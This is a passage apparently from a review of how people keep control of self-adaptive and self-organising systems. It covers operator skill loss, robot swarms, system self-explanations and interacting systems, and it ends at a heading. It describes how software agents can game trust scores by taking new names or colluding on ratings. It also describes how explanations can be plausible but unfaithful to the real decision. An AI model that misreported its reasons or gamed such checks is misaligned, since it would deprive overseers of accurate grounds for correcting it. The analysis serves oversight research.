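This is closer to human control than the DCAS model because the operator can change the plan as well as carry it out. It also requires much more communication, which suits a search that lasts for hours better than a fault that needs a response within seconds. A machine that requests help only when its confidence is low won't do so when it is wrong with high confidence. For example, the corroded detector cable doesn't lower the junction controller's confidence in its data, so the controller won't request help. People therefore need to be able to step in without being asked, which requires them to be watching.

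### Skills that people seldom use

In a 1983 article on automated industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem for operators who seldom need to intervene. They lose skills they don't practise, and people are poor at monitoring a display on which almost nothing happens. Yet operators have to take over when the automation can no longer cope, which is when the task is hardest. Her argument applies directly to the ideal of a low α and a high β, because the less often people intervene, the less practice they have when they need their wide powers.

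Research on pilots suggests that thinking skills fade sooner than hand-flying skills. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots could still scan the instruments and fly by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that the automation normally did for them, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. The study was small, and pilots train more regularly than most operators. Still, a traffic engineer taking over an unfamiliar network would need the skills that suffered, because working out which green time to change is harder than changing it.

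Skill loss also changes the conclusions of the DCAS model, which treats training as fixed. Suppose an operator without stress has a training level of 0.45, and so succeeds 45 per cent of the time. If the system calls on the operator only now and then, a year with too little practice might lower that level to 0.35. Under the model's formula, the chance of success then drops to about 12 per cent. The automatic routine is now the better choice over a 200-second period, so the system stops calling on the operator, who then gets no practice at all. A series of individually reasonable decisions can therefore leave nobody able to do the job.

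A system could avoid this by making people's understanding one of its goals. Cámara (2026), in *Rethinking Software Development as a Self-Adaptive Socio-Technical System*, applies this idea to teams in which people and AI agents write software together. Agents can now change a program faster than people can reorganise the work around them. Cámara therefore proposes a feedback loop that adjusts who takes part, how much authority the agents have, what information each participant receives, and how the team checks the results.

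Cámara's example is an online service that has to delete customers' personal data on request but keep the transaction records that the law requires. An agent starts the work alone. If it isn't clear why certain records must be kept, the system brings in a person to clarify the requirement. If the change looks risky, a specialist agent writes the code, and a separate check follows. Even after all the checks pass, the system may ask a person to go through the change step by step. This walkthrough is meant to prevent "cognitive debt" rather than to find errors. Other researchers use that term for the gradual loss of a team's understanding of its own software.

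Cámara modelled these choices as a decision process with four stages (explore, implement, verify and review), each with a low-resource option and a more thorough one. For some combinations of risk and priorities, the walkthrough was worth the resources it used even though the software had passed its checks. When saving resources mattered most, leaving the agents to work alone could be good enough. The probabilities and resource figures were invented, and the model reduced human understanding to a single simplified variable. The result therefore shows only that such a goal can change the system's decisions, not how many walkthroughs a team needs or whether they work. Cámara also cites evidence that people may accept an AI system's judgments, even wrong ones, with little scrutiny, and a person who does this during a walkthrough learns little from it.

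Practice might be more effective if people had to make decisions themselves. For example, engineers in a traffic department could regularly retime a simulated junction by hand, in the simulator where the learning system already tests its plans. This would keep up their skills without delaying real drivers. It would not increase β, since nobody would be controlling the real junction, but the engineers would be better prepared to do so.

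### Commands that come too early

A self-organising system may respond badly to a command that comes too early, even if the operator is skilled and attentive. Operators usually worry about the opposite mistake, acting too late. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Pittsburgh, including Katia Sycara and Michael Lewis, have studied the effect of early commands on robot swarms. They use the term "neglect benevolence" for cases in which the swarm does better if its operator leaves it alone for a while before giving a new command.

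A single robot is enough to show how waiting can help. Suppose the robot slows down as it approaches its goal *g*, so that its position *x* changes according to

d*x*/d*t* = 0.1(*g* − *x*),

with distances in metres and time in seconds. It has just left 0 for a goal at 100 metres when the operator decides that it should go to 20 metres instead, and stop within a metre of that point.

| Operator waits | Robot's position when the command arrives | Total time to come within a metre of the new goal and stay there |
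|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 0 metres | 30 seconds |
| 2.1 seconds | 19 metres | 2.1 seconds |
| 5.1 seconds | 40 metres | 35 seconds |

If the operator gives the command at once, the robot starts at only 2 metres per second and slows down from there. If the operator waits for 2.1 seconds, the robot keeps heading for the distant goal at more than 8 metres per second, so it covers the distance quickly and the command then only has to keep it where it is. Waiting for 5.1 seconds is worse than not waiting, because the robot goes too far and has to return. The example assumes that the robot can change its speed instantly. A real robot cannot, so the benefit of waiting would be smaller in practice.

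In a swarm, every robot also reacts to its neighbours, and the best moment to intervene is much harder to see. The researchers asked people to redirect a simulated swarm from one formation to another and compared their timing with the calculated optimum. They reported in 2015 that people could learn to come close to the best time, and that seeing the quantities on which the robots were converging could help them do better. This is encouraging, though the participants had a clear goal and could practise the same kind of task repeatedly, unlike an operator who intervenes twice a year.

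Something similar could happen in a traffic network. Suppose the controllers at five junctions are coordinating a new green wave at midday, and for a few minutes cars stop at every light. An engineer who sees the queues and restores the morning plan may interrupt the process just before it succeeds, and the controllers then have to start again. The controllers already wait for an action to take effect before they evaluate it, and people working with the network need at least as much information about how long a change normally takes.

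Waiting is sensible only if the system can safely continue in the meantime. If two factory carts are about to collide, the operator has to stop them immediately. Designers could therefore make stop commands take effect at once. For a change of goal or plan, the display could show the predicted results of acting now and of acting a minute later. The operator should still be free to ignore advice to wait, because the prediction comes from the system's own models and may miss something the operator has seen. In traffic control, for example, the operator may have seen an ambulance in the queue that the detectors counted as a van.

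## Whether a system's explanations help people control it

An engineer who sees cars stopping at every light would like to know why the controllers are doing this before deciding whether to wait or restore the morning plan. Many researchers therefore want adaptive systems to explain their behaviour. In *Self-explanation in Adaptive Systems* (2012), Bencomo, Welsh and colleagues argued that such systems can surprise both customers and developers, so a system has to win its customers' confidence and help its developers understand the surprising behaviour. Adepu, Li and colleagues add in *Modeling and Analysis of Explanation for Secure Industrial Control Systems* (2022) that an explanation may make an operator better at intervening and, if necessary, overriding the system.

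An explanation can make people more confident in a system without helping them understand it or intervene better. Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026) write in *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* that "a feeling of understanding" arises when people can see why a system makes its decisions. An engineer with this feeling may leave in place a bad plan that they would otherwise have questioned. So evidence that people like explanations, or trust a system more because of them, doesn't show whether explanations help them control it.

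### Explanation, transparency and explainable AI

Beyer and colleagues define self-explainability as the ability to produce explanations of behaviour at runtime. Such an explanation must include the behaviour, the features of the situation that led to it, and at least one reason. A traffic-signal controller might report, for example, "The main road got ten more seconds of green because its queue had doubled." A log of every detector reading and signal command contains far more information, but the reader has to find the reason in it. Beyer and colleagues regard the openness such a log provides as interpretability, a passive property, whereas a self-explaining system actively produces an explanation for a particular audience.

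Explainable AI, a neighbouring field, tries to give people insight into AI models. Two of its common methods, LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output. Beyer and colleagues don't count the result as an explanation, because a ranking of inputs doesn't on its own give a reason for the output. Self-explanation also covers more than AI models. A junction's green time might result from a learned traffic forecast, a fixed minimum set by an engineer and an agreement with the next junction. Explaining only the forecast would leave out the other two.

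The word "self" can be read loosely. Beyer and colleagues accept an added component that explains the system from outside. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) also separates the system that explains from the one that needs explaining, as when a phone app explains why a coffee machine did not carry out an order. Some explanations are mainly for the system's own use. *Efficient Self-Adaptation through Explanation-Driven White-Box Optimization* (2026) describes a system that uses explanations internally to make its decisions more efficient, with better human understanding as a possible side effect.

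### The MAB-EX loop at a narrow passage

In *Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems*, Blumreiter, Greenyer and colleagues (2019) proposed MAB-EX (monitor, analyse, build, explain), a design that several later projects have built on. It follows the MAPE loop of self-adaptive systems, but instead of planning new behaviour, it builds an explanation of behaviour that has occurred or is about to.

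In one example, roadworks have narrowed a road. Approaching cars register with a controller, which tells each driver to pass or stop. One driver has to stop even though the roadworks are in the opposite lane and the road ahead looks free.

The monitoring step records which lane the car is in and how the controller responded. It could also record the driver's questions, earlier explanations or even facial expressions, which might show whether an explanation was satisfactory.

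The analysis step decides whether anything needs explaining. At the passage, a fixed rule calls for an explanation when a car on the free lane has been refused entry. In general, the loop starts an explanation when somebody asks for one or when it detects something unusual. Blumreiter and colleagues suggest looking for irregular sensor readings, sudden changes in how a person uses the system, and series of commands that contradict one another and achieve nothing.

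The system builds the explanation using a model of which events cause which reactions. Here the causes are that another car is already coming through from the far side and that an emergency vehicle has registered behind it. The last step presents these causes in a form that suits the recipient, such as a sentence on the driver's display. If the driver asks why a priority vehicle has registered, the system can search its past states and answer that the vehicle is an emergency vehicle. *From Specification Models to Explanation Models* (2022) keeps the last two steps separate because different people need different presentations of the same cause.

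Blumreiter and colleagues describe two kinds of explanation model. One is a tree that engineers write by hand, with "vehicle stops" at the root and the possible reasons as branches. Each branch has a condition to check and a sentence to display. Engineers can easily add such a tree to an existing system, but it covers only what they foresaw. The other is a set of executable rules, such as "if a car is passing from the other direction, refuse entry", each with its own explanatory sentence. The system could run these rules forward to answer questions like "When will I be allowed to pass?"

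Both kinds become outdated when a system learns new behaviour. MAB-EX therefore includes a component that updates the model from observations or by asking experts. If a car makes an emergency manoeuvre in weather that the model does not cover, the explanation has to wait for the update. This delay is a weakness because people most need an immediate explanation when the behaviour is unfamiliar.

The analysis step can also miss faults that look normal. The corroded detector cable, for example, may produce steady readings and ordinary signal plans, so nothing would trigger an explanation. An engineer who suspected a fault could still ask for one, which is a good reason to let people request explanations at any time. Blumreiter and colleagues sketched the narrow-passage example to show how the loop works and did not test it on drivers.

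### Much design, little testing

Beyer and colleagues searched four digital libraries for work published since 2000 on systems that explain, interpret, diagnose or reflect on themselves. They found 507 publications and kept 105 after reading them. Only 24 of these met their definition of self-explainability. They classified 11 of the 24 as theories or concepts, most of the others as architectures, and four as working technologies or practical use cases. The search may have missed relevant studies that use only the term "explainable", but it is the broadest survey of the field so far.

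The review also proposes a scale of self-explainability. The examples in the last column show what each level could mean at a road junction.

| Level | Name | At a junction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No explainability | The engineer sees only the signal settings. |
| 1 | Explainability | The engineer can look up the reason for a setting while the system runs. |
| 2 | Self-explainability | The system recognises that a setting needs explaining and displays the reason unprompted. |
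| 3 | Target-specific | Drivers, engineers and neighbouring junctions each get a suitable version. |
| 4 | Adaptable | The system adjusts its explanations to the individual and elaborates on request. |
| 5 | Full | It can explain all its past, present, future and hypothetical behaviour to everyone concerned. |

Beyer and colleagues rate no system that has been built above level 2. They place eight of these systems at level 1 and five at level 2. Everything they rate higher is still a plan, including MAB-EX, whose vision they place at level 4 in their text but level 3 in their table.

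The scale ranks systems by their ability to explain themselves, not by how much they help an operator. A system that explains itself only on request stays at level 1, even though requests can uncover faults that the system has not recognised. Moving up the scale also does not require evidence that the explanations are accurate, so a level 4 system could give each engineer a false account tailored to their preferences.

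Beyer and colleagues found no accepted standard for evaluating explanations. Many researchers prefer scores that a computer can calculate, because studies with people are slow and expensive. In a typical user study, people do a task with and without explanations. The researchers then either ask them whether the explanations helped or measure their performance, for instance by how long they took or how many clicks they needed.

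### Scores without people

A recent experiment shows how much can be learned from computed scores. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) studied a simulated bike-sharing service with five stations, modelled on New York's. A program trained by reinforcement learning decided how many bikes to move and between which stations. During training, it tried actions and received a numerical reward for good results, mainly for avoiding shortages.

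The researchers compared four methods of producing counterfactual explanations, which present a similar situation where the program would have acted differently. For example, an explanation might show that the program would not have sent ten bikes to a station if that station had already had twelve. They applied each method to 100 situations where the choice of action made a large difference.

| Method | Where the alternative comes from | Time per explanation | Features changed | Plausible results |
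|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | A trained neural network generates it | Under 1 millisecond | 69% | 82% |
| RACCER-HTS | A tree search through possible actions | 191 seconds | 31% | 100% |
| RACCER-Advance | An evolutionary search through future actions | 35 seconds | 57% | 100% |
| RACCER-Rewind | An evolutionary search through changed past actions | 71 seconds | 59% | 100% |

A result counted as plausible if no station stored, lent or was short of more bikes than its capacity. So nearly a fifth of the fastest method's explanations described stations that exceeded this limit. That method also needed more than half a day of training beforehand.

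The share of changed features may matter more to an operator. Of the 38 features in the program's description of the service, the fastest method changed about 26 on average, and the method that changed the fewest still changed about 12. Learning that the program would have acted differently if 26 features had been different tells an operator little about why it acted as it did. The method with the fewest changes takes over three minutes, which is acceptable for reviewing past decisions but often too slow for questioning a decision before it takes effect.

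This experiment did not measure understanding, confidence or intervention. Gajcin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how useful the explanations are to people, and they call for user studies.

### Engineers reading a dashboard

*A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems* (Metzger, Laufer and colleagues, 2023) reports a test with people. The system was a web application that learns when to add or remove servers and how much optional content to show. It aims for satisfied users, high revenue and low running costs, and uses a neural network to estimate the long-term reward of each action.

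Their technique, XRL-DINE, trains a separate learner for each goal and shows how much each one contributed to a decision. For every goal, it subtracts the value of the worst action from the values of the others. The following invented numbers resemble a case that they discuss:

| Goal | Add a server | Change nothing | Remove a server |
|---|---|---|---|
| User satisfaction | 10 | 12 | 0 |
| Revenue | 5 | 2 | 0 |
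| Running costs | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 15 | 18 | 7 |

The program changes nothing because that option has the highest total. User satisfaction contributes most to this total, but without running costs, adding a server would have the highest total, by 15 to 14. This explanation could help an engineer who thinks the application should grow, because it shows that the weight of running costs, which the engineer controls, is the setting to change.

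In the study, 54 software engineers, most of them students or researchers, used a dashboard with this information to answer eight multiple-choice questions. The questions covered why the application was in a certain state, why the program had preferred one action and how certain it was, and which goals it was pursuing. Participants did not see the reward formula, so they had to work out the priorities from the dashboard.

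On average, participants answered 76 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 21 per cent expected from guessing. A third answered all eight correctly. The two hardest questions, answered correctly by 61 and 63 per cent, were among those about why the program had chosen one action over another and how certain it was. An operator considering an override would need this information most. Only 22 participants had correctly answered all the control questions about the introductory text, and they averaged 82 per cent on the tasks.

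Metzger and colleagues also asked for opinions of the dashboard. Of the ratings of its usefulness, 64 per cent were positive and 15 per cent negative. For ease of use, 53 per cent were positive and 28 per cent negative.

The study therefore measured understanding and perceived usefulness. It did not measure whether the participants' confidence in the program was justified, or ask them to correct it. It also had no control group. Metzger and colleagues argued that a comparison would have been unfair because people without the dashboard could realistically only have guessed. But a control group could have received the reward formula and a plain record of past actions, which many engineers would have in practice. The 76 per cent result shows that engineers can read the dashboard, but not how much it adds to what they could have learned without it.

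### Judging a robot's plan

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, led by David Garlan, used a control group. SoS-VO's *Spotlight on Lablet Research #10* reports that they gave online participants fixed priorities among three objectives for a robot's journey: speed, safety and not intruding on people. The participants then saw a route proposed by the robot, which might have been pursuing different priorities, and judged whether the route was the best available for the priorities they had been given.

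All participants saw the route's predicted duration, safety and intrusiveness, and one group also received an explanation. The team's method justifies a plan by comparing it with alternatives, for example by showing that a faster route is less safe.

The odds of a correct judgement were 3.8 times as high with the explanation (95 per cent confidence interval 2.04 to 7.07). If half the answers in the control group were right, about 79 per cent would be right in the group given the explanation, with a range of 67 to 88 per cent across the confidence interval. This is the best evidence here that explanations help people control a system, because people must recognise that a machine's priorities are wrong before they can correct it.

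The experiment also measured confidence, with a score from −4 to +4 that rewarded people for being confident when they were right. The group with explanations scored 1.73 points higher on average. More correct answers could produce this difference on their own, so it doesn't show that explanations made people's confidence more reliable. If everyone always reported a confidence of 3, counted as +3 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, going from 50 to 79 per cent correct would raise the average score by 1.74 without anyone getting better at knowing when to be confident.

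The participants also judged only one proposal at a time, knew that the robot might have the wrong priorities, and did not have to do anything about a bad plan. A traffic engineer has to notice a bad plan among many good ones, choose a better one and act in time.

Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues studied unmanned vehicles in *Explainable Autonomy* (2018). According to Blumreiter and colleagues, they found that explanations gave operators a more accurate idea of what the vehicles were doing and why. This too is evidence about understanding, and it doesn't show whether the operators would have intervened more successfully.

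### When an explanation is worth the wait

In *Explanations for Human-on-the-loop*, Li, Adepu and colleagues (2020) consider an operator who watches a self-adaptive system and intervenes when one of its decisions looks questionable. They treat explaining as an action the system can take, and describe each explanation by its content, its effect on the operator and its drawbacks. The drawbacks include the delay while the operator reads it and the possibility that the operator makes a bad judgement. The system uses a probabilistic model to predict the results of explaining, and gives an explanation only if this improves the expected outcome.

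A simplified version of the calculation shows what the decision depends on. Suppose a fraction *q* of a system's plans are bad. An explanation raises the operator's chance of stopping a bad plan from *d*₀ to *d*₁, and changes the chance of wrongly stopping a good one from *f*₀ to *f*₁. Stopping a bad plan saves *B*, stopping a good one loses *W*, and the delay costs *C*. The explanation is worthwhile if

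*q*(*d*₁ − *d*₀)*B* − (1 − *q*)(*f*₁ − *f*₀)*W* > *C*.

In a traffic network, a bad plan might add 200 hours to drivers' total waiting time, and stopping a good one might add 40. Suppose explanations raise the chance that the engineer stops a bad plan from 30 to 70 per cent, but also raise the chance of stopping a good one from 5 to 10 per cent, because they give the engineer more to object to. If one plan in ten is bad, explaining saves 8 hours and adds 1.8 on average, so it is worthwhile if the delay while the engineer reads adds less than 6.2 hours. If only one plan in fifty is bad, explaining saves 1.6 hours and adds 1.96, so it increases waiting overall even if the engineer can read the explanation instantly.

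The calculation also represents the whole dispute in one term, *d*₁ − *d*₀. If explanations mainly reassure people, the engineer will stop fewer bad plans than without them, and the term will be negative. The experiments above do little to establish its value, because none measured how often people stopped a bad plan in operation. Adepu and colleagues later evaluated the framework on a realistic industrial control system, but anyone who applies it elsewhere still needs figures for how explanations affect the operators there.

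In *Reasoning about When to Provide Explanation for Human-in-the-loop Self-Adaptive Systems*, Li, Cámara and colleagues (2020) apply similar reasoning to operators who make changes that software cannot. Their example is a news website facing a possible denial-of-service attack, in which attackers flood a site with requests. They describe an explanation by how it affects the operator's ability to make these changes, and weigh this effect against drawbacks such as delay.

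This is a sensible way to avoid sending operators too many messages but, like requests for help, it fails when the system is confidently wrong, because the system will then underestimate *q* and withhold an explanation that the operator needed. The calculation should therefore apply only to explanations that people haven't requested.

### Plausible and wrong

All of this assumes that the explanation is true. Blumreiter and colleagues mention research on "rationalisation", in which a neural network translates a program's situation and action into the kind of reason a person might give. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the program decided, and these reasons may not.

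Suppose a corroded detector cable makes a busy side street look empty, so the traffic-light controller gives the main road more green time. If the system explains that the main road has more green because its traffic is heavy, and traffic there is heavy, the engineer will probably agree and move on. It would be much more useful to explain that the main road has more green because the side street is empty. That is wrong about the street, but it is the actual reason for the controller's decision, and an engineer who can see the queue on a camera will know at once that something is wrong with the detector.

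Leue and colleagues propose making the correctness of explanations part of the definition of explainability. The earlier definitions they compare refer mainly to the recipient's understanding. In principle, a false explanation does not produce understanding, but a researcher who only asks people whether they feel better informed cannot tell whether they actually understand.

Beyer and colleagues describe a system that prompts a language model to judge whether a web address belongs to a phishing site and to justify its answer in at most forty words. The justification may be clear and coherent, but nothing in this procedure ensures that the model reached its verdict for the stated reasons.

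Engineers can test an explanation's faithfulness by changing the stated cause in a simulator and checking whether the decision changes. If they change only one cause at a time, they may wrongly reject a faithful explanation when another cause is enough to produce the same decision. At the narrow passage, the emergency vehicle is a real reason for the refusal, but removing it alone would make no difference because the other car would still be in the way. The controller lets the driver pass only when the engineer removes both.

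Engineers can also build explanations from the rules that control the system, as Blumreiter and colleagues point out for their executable scenarios. An explanation can then cite only rules that played a part in the decision. But someone still has to write the sentence attached to each rule, and may describe the rule wrongly. The method is also hard to apply to neural networks, which have no such rules.

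A faithful explanation need not be complete. Beyer and colleagues note that every explanation simplifies, and that a full report of the system's behaviour would be useless to most readers. For control, an omission matters if the missing information would have changed what the engineer does. An engineer can usually do without the length of the signal cycle, but needs to know that the side street's detector has reported the same value since midnight.

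### An experiment on intervention

Researchers could settle much of the dispute by letting traffic engineers supervise a simulated network whose controllers propose a new plan every few minutes. Most of the plans would be good, but some would rely on a broken detector or badly weighted goals. A few of the good plans would look wrong at first, for example because they cause brief queues before a green wave forms.

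The researchers would randomly assign each engineer one of three displays. The first would show only the plan and its predicted delay. The second would add an explanation that the researchers had tested for faithfulness, and the third would instead add an equally fluent explanation with a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the decision. The researchers would record how many bad plans the engineers stop, how many good ones they leave alone, how long they take, and drivers' total waiting time. They would also ask the engineers about their understanding and confidence, to see whether these predict successful intervention.

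If faithful explanations help people control the system, engineers who receive them should stop more bad plans without stopping many more good ones, and drivers should wait less. If explanations mainly reassure, the irrelevant reasons should raise confidence about as much as the faithful ones, and neither should improve decisions. The engineers might also understand the system better but intervene no more successfully, probably because they lack time or suitable controls, in which case better explanations would not help them.

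Such an experiment is feasible. It would need about 170 independent decisions on bad plans for each display to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 65 per cent in the share of bad plans stopped. The actual number would be somewhat higher, because decisions by the same engineer tend to resemble each other. Keeping bad plans rare, as they are in practice, would be harder. If every third plan were bad, the engineers would stay alert and read every explanation closely, which they are unlikely to do in a control room where almost nothing goes wrong for months.

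## Whether control lasts when systems learn new behaviour or join other systems

Most designs for keeping adaptive systems under control assume that the operator owns every part of the system, knows where it ends, and has a complete list of what its controllers can do. An observer measures only the parts it has access to, a verified limit covers only the actions somebody has described, and a stop switch works only on equipment its user is allowed to switch off. But in city traffic, for example, many drivers follow navigation apps that belong to outside companies, so the city doesn't own the system that decides where the cars go. A controller that learns may also encounter situations or take actions that its designers didn't anticipate.

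### Systems that nobody meant to connect

*Interwoven Systems* (Bellman, Tomforde and Würtz) calls systems "interwoven" when they influence one another in ways their designers did not fully anticipate. The systems may be of quite different kinds, have different owners, and affect each other only through the physical world or through people. Such a combination often has no overall purpose, and it may form in an emergency or almost by accident over many years (Tomforde, Rudolph and colleagues, 2016, *An Organic Computing Perspective on Self-Improving System Interweaving at Runtime*).

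One example is the 2007 failure of Skype, the internet telephone service. After a Microsoft Windows update, a huge number of computers restarted at about the same time and then tried to log in to Skype together. The network, which relied on its users' machines, was short of capacity at the time. The chain reaction disrupted Skype's automatic recovery routines, and the service was down for about two days. Gmail failed for about 150 minutes in 2009 after routine maintenance at one European data centre. Other centres took over its work, but a rule that kept data close to its owner overloaded them one after another. Google ran all these centres, so such failures can happen even when one company controls the whole system.

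Traffic lights and route guidance can also influence each other, because guidance changes the traffic and the lights respond to it. A small calculation shows how two sensible systems can do harm together. Suppose drivers can choose between roads A and B, and A carries *x* extra cars per hour. With fixed lights, each extra car adds 0.1 seconds to the travel time on A relative to B. In each round, the guidance system reduces *x* by 5 for every second by which A is slower, so the imbalance halves each time, from 100 cars to 50 and then to 25.

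Now suppose the lights adapt by giving the busier road more green time, which lowers A's delay relative to B's by 0.14 seconds for each extra car. A is now faster by 0.04 seconds per extra car, so the guidance system sends more traffic there. Each round multiplies *x* by 1.2, and an imbalance of 100 cars grows to about 620 after ten rounds. An engineer who examined either system alone would find nothing wrong, because the lights favour the larger group of drivers and the guidance system recommends the faster road.

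### Why no single controller can know enough

A supervisor above both systems could detect this loop, but Bellman and colleagues consider a master controller infeasible for an interwoven system as a whole. It would need detailed, up-to-date knowledge of every participant's goals, resources and circumstances, which keep changing. It might also have no right to give orders. *Self-improving System Integration* (Bellman, Botev and colleagues, 2018), a review of five years of workshops on the subject, describes the main challenge as improving how systems work together without full knowledge of the other systems or authority over them.

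The lack of authority seems the harder problem. The city could stop the runaway loop by limiting how many cars per hour the app sends to road A. To do this, it would need to know only the flow on two roads, but it would also need the power to impose the limit on the app's owner. Bellman and colleagues insist that global constraints on behaviour must be enforceable, yet they describe a system with no final authority. They mention antitrust law as a possible model, but antitrust law depends on courts and regulators outside the market.

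Tomforde and colleagues propose making integration a continual process. Engineers traditionally connect the parts of a system, test the result and certify it once, which no longer works if the parts keep changing. In the proposed approach, each system has its own observer and controller with added abilities. The observer looks for influences from other systems. The controller keeps models of possible partners, chooses which to work with, and publishes a description of its own abilities and current state. Shared software helps the systems find one another and exchange information about which of them are reliable.

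An observer can look for influences by checking whether its own results correlate with what another system does. The junction controller might find that its queues grow whenever the app recommends road A. But rain could cause both, so the controller would have to vary its own behaviour and check whether the app's recommendations change. Sets of systems can also have too many pairs to test reliably. With 300 systems there are 44,850 pairs, and a test with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would produce about 450 false alarms even if no influences existed.

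A system that detects an influence won't necessarily act on it. Bellman and colleagues suggest designing each system's objectives so that its own score falls when another system enters a "red" range. If the app lost points whenever the queue on road A reached the previous junction, it could protect its score by sending cars elsewhere. However, the app's owner would have to accept the penalty, and a system could get better treatment by falsely reporting that it was in the red.

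The 2018 review also says that people must be able to understand the combined system and control it in critical cases, and it calls for entirely new ways of communicating with the collective. This is still left to future work. For now, owners can mainly set limits for their own systems or disconnect them. That would be enough in the traffic example, because the imbalance starts to shrink as soon as the engineer returns the lights to fixed timing. But the engineer would have to realise that the adaptive lights are part of the problem, even though they appear to be working well.

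### Trust among strangers

A system that works with unknown partners has to decide which of them to rely on. Computational trust is an estimate, based on past behaviour, of how likely another system is to do what it has agreed to do. Reputation extends this by including other systems' experiences. A simple formula for such an estimate is

*T* = (*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2),

where *s* is the number of agreements kept and *f* the number broken. A newcomer starts at 0.5, and a system that has kept eight agreements out of ten has a score of 0.75.

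Organic computing researchers have studied trust in volunteer grids, where software agents run computing jobs for one another on different owners' machines. Some ways to cheat are easy to see from how an agent's trust score is calculated from the agreements it has kept. An agent that has kept one agreement out of six has a score of 0.25, but it can return under a new name and start again at 0.5. Another agent might complete 98 small jobs honestly and then fail to complete a very large one, which lowers its score only from 0.99 to 0.98. Engineers can respond by tying identities to something hard to replace and by giving large jobs more weight in the score. A group of agents can also give one another false good ratings, which are harder to detect because honest partners rate each other well too.

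Bellman and colleagues describe "trust communities", in which agents that trust one another work together and exclude those that are faulty or malicious. The researchers also added forgiveness. Without it, an agent that fails because of a power cut may never get another job through which to repair its reputation. The review reports that trust and forgiveness can make communication in sensor networks more reliable and reduce overhead, but gives no figures.

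These scores help agents choose partners, but they help people control the system only indirectly. They measure whether agents keep their agreements, not whether those agreements are good for anyone else. For example, the agents of two delivery firms might score well for keeping an agreement to block a third firm from a loading bay.

### Rules borrowed from lasting institutions

Jeremy Pitt, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, looked to human institutions for rules that would make cooperation last. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom had studied communities that shared fisheries, forests or irrigation water, some of them for centuries. She identified eight principles that the lasting arrangements tended to follow. For example, membership was clear, the people affected by the rules could help change them, members monitored one another, and penalties started mild and grew with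 repeated offences. In 2012 Pitt, Julia Schaumeier and Alexander Artikis expressed six of the principles as logical rules that software agents could follow. In their simulations, the principles helped institutions survive and keep their members.

Suppose ten electric cars share a charging station that can't supply all of them at full power. An agent that takes more than its share might get a warning the first time, a smaller allocation the second time, and a day's exclusion the third. Explicit rules like these help people keep control because an engineer can look up what each agent was allowed to do, and can change a penalty without understanding how the agents make decisions.

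The comparison with human communities has limits. Villagers who share an irrigation canal know each other and can't copy themselves, which may not be true of software agents. An institution can also last a long time while harming outsiders, as some cartels do. One of Ostrom's principles requires outside authorities to respect the members' right to organise themselves. This protects villagers from a distant government, but if designers applied it strictly to machines, it would stop people from interfering with the machines' arrangements. A city that let agents manage its charging stations would presumably want to keep the right to overrule them.

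### Whose goals count

Good rules for cooperation don't settle what the systems should do when their owners want different things. Bellman and colleagues list several possible policies. Systems could refuse all compromise, guarantee every participant a minimum, or take turns at getting everything they want. Suppose a city, a bus company and a delivery firm each rate three plans for a shared street from 0 to 10:

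| Plan | City | Bus company | Delivery firm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lorries | 10 | 9 | 2 | 21 |
| Lorries at certain hours | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Lorries at any time | 1 | 4 | 10 | 15 |

Choosing the highest total would ban lorries, but a rule that nobody may fall below 5 would allow them at certain hours. If the owners took turns, the street would be free of lorries two days out of three. If they all refused to compromise, they would reach no agreement.

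The totals also depend on how each owner uses the scale. If the delivery firm doubled all its ratings, the totals would become 23, 24 and 25, and lorries could use the street at any time. Residents and cyclists have no ratings, because they don't own a system that takes part.

Bellman and colleagues present these policies as possibilities without choosing among them. The choice is political, and software can't make it legitimate. For a street, the city council could choose a policy before the systems start to negotiate, but many interwoven systems have no body with that kind of authority. In those cases, the outcome is likely to favour whoever can most easily do without an agreement.

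### A further loop that watches the learner

A system with one owner and a clear boundary can still become hard to control when it meets conditions its training did not cover. In *Lifelong Self-Adaptation*, Gheibi and Weyns (2022) address this by adding a second feedback loop that monitors the learning part of the first. They tested it in a simulation of the Leuven sensor network, which was also used to test ActivFORMS. A learning program predicted the network's data loss and energy use under each of 216 settings, and the system chose the best setting. But if nearby building work causes radio interference, those predictions may become inaccurate.

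The added loop runs after every 20 cycles of the network. It stores the data the learner received, the learner's settings and the resulting actions, then checks whether the new data resemble any earlier situation. For each known situation, it has an auto-encoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct one kind of data. If all the auto-encoders produce clearly different results for the new data than for the old data, the loop registers a new situation and retrains the learner on data from it.

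Gheibi and Weyns ran the simulation for 1,500 cycles, equivalent to ten days. In the scenario with added interference, even the best possible choices led to a median data loss of 8.84 per cent. The learner lost 19.56 per cent without the extra loop and about 11.5 per cent with it, or about 10 per cent if it could also switch to a second learning method.

Retraining the learner on all past data in every cycle worked about as well, but it took longer each time and would have exceeded the available nine and a half minutes after 6,500 cycles, or about six weeks. The extra loop also has an advantage for human control because it detects when conditions have changed. It found 18 new situations in the ten simulated days, few enough for an engineer to look at each one. But it can't identify whether the cause is building work, a broken antenna or somebody jamming the signal.

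A second test added human help to the loop. The system had to identify gases using sensors that became less reliable with age. Whenever the loop detected a new situation, it selected the five readings out of 20 that the learner was least certain about and sent them to an operator to label. Average accuracy was 88 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for a learner regularly retrained without the loop and 35 per cent for one trained only in advance. However, the "operator" was a file of correct answers, so the test did not show how the loop would perform if a person answered late or made mistakes. Misidentifying about one gas in eight would also still be dangerous in a plant.

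### Outcomes that nobody has ranked

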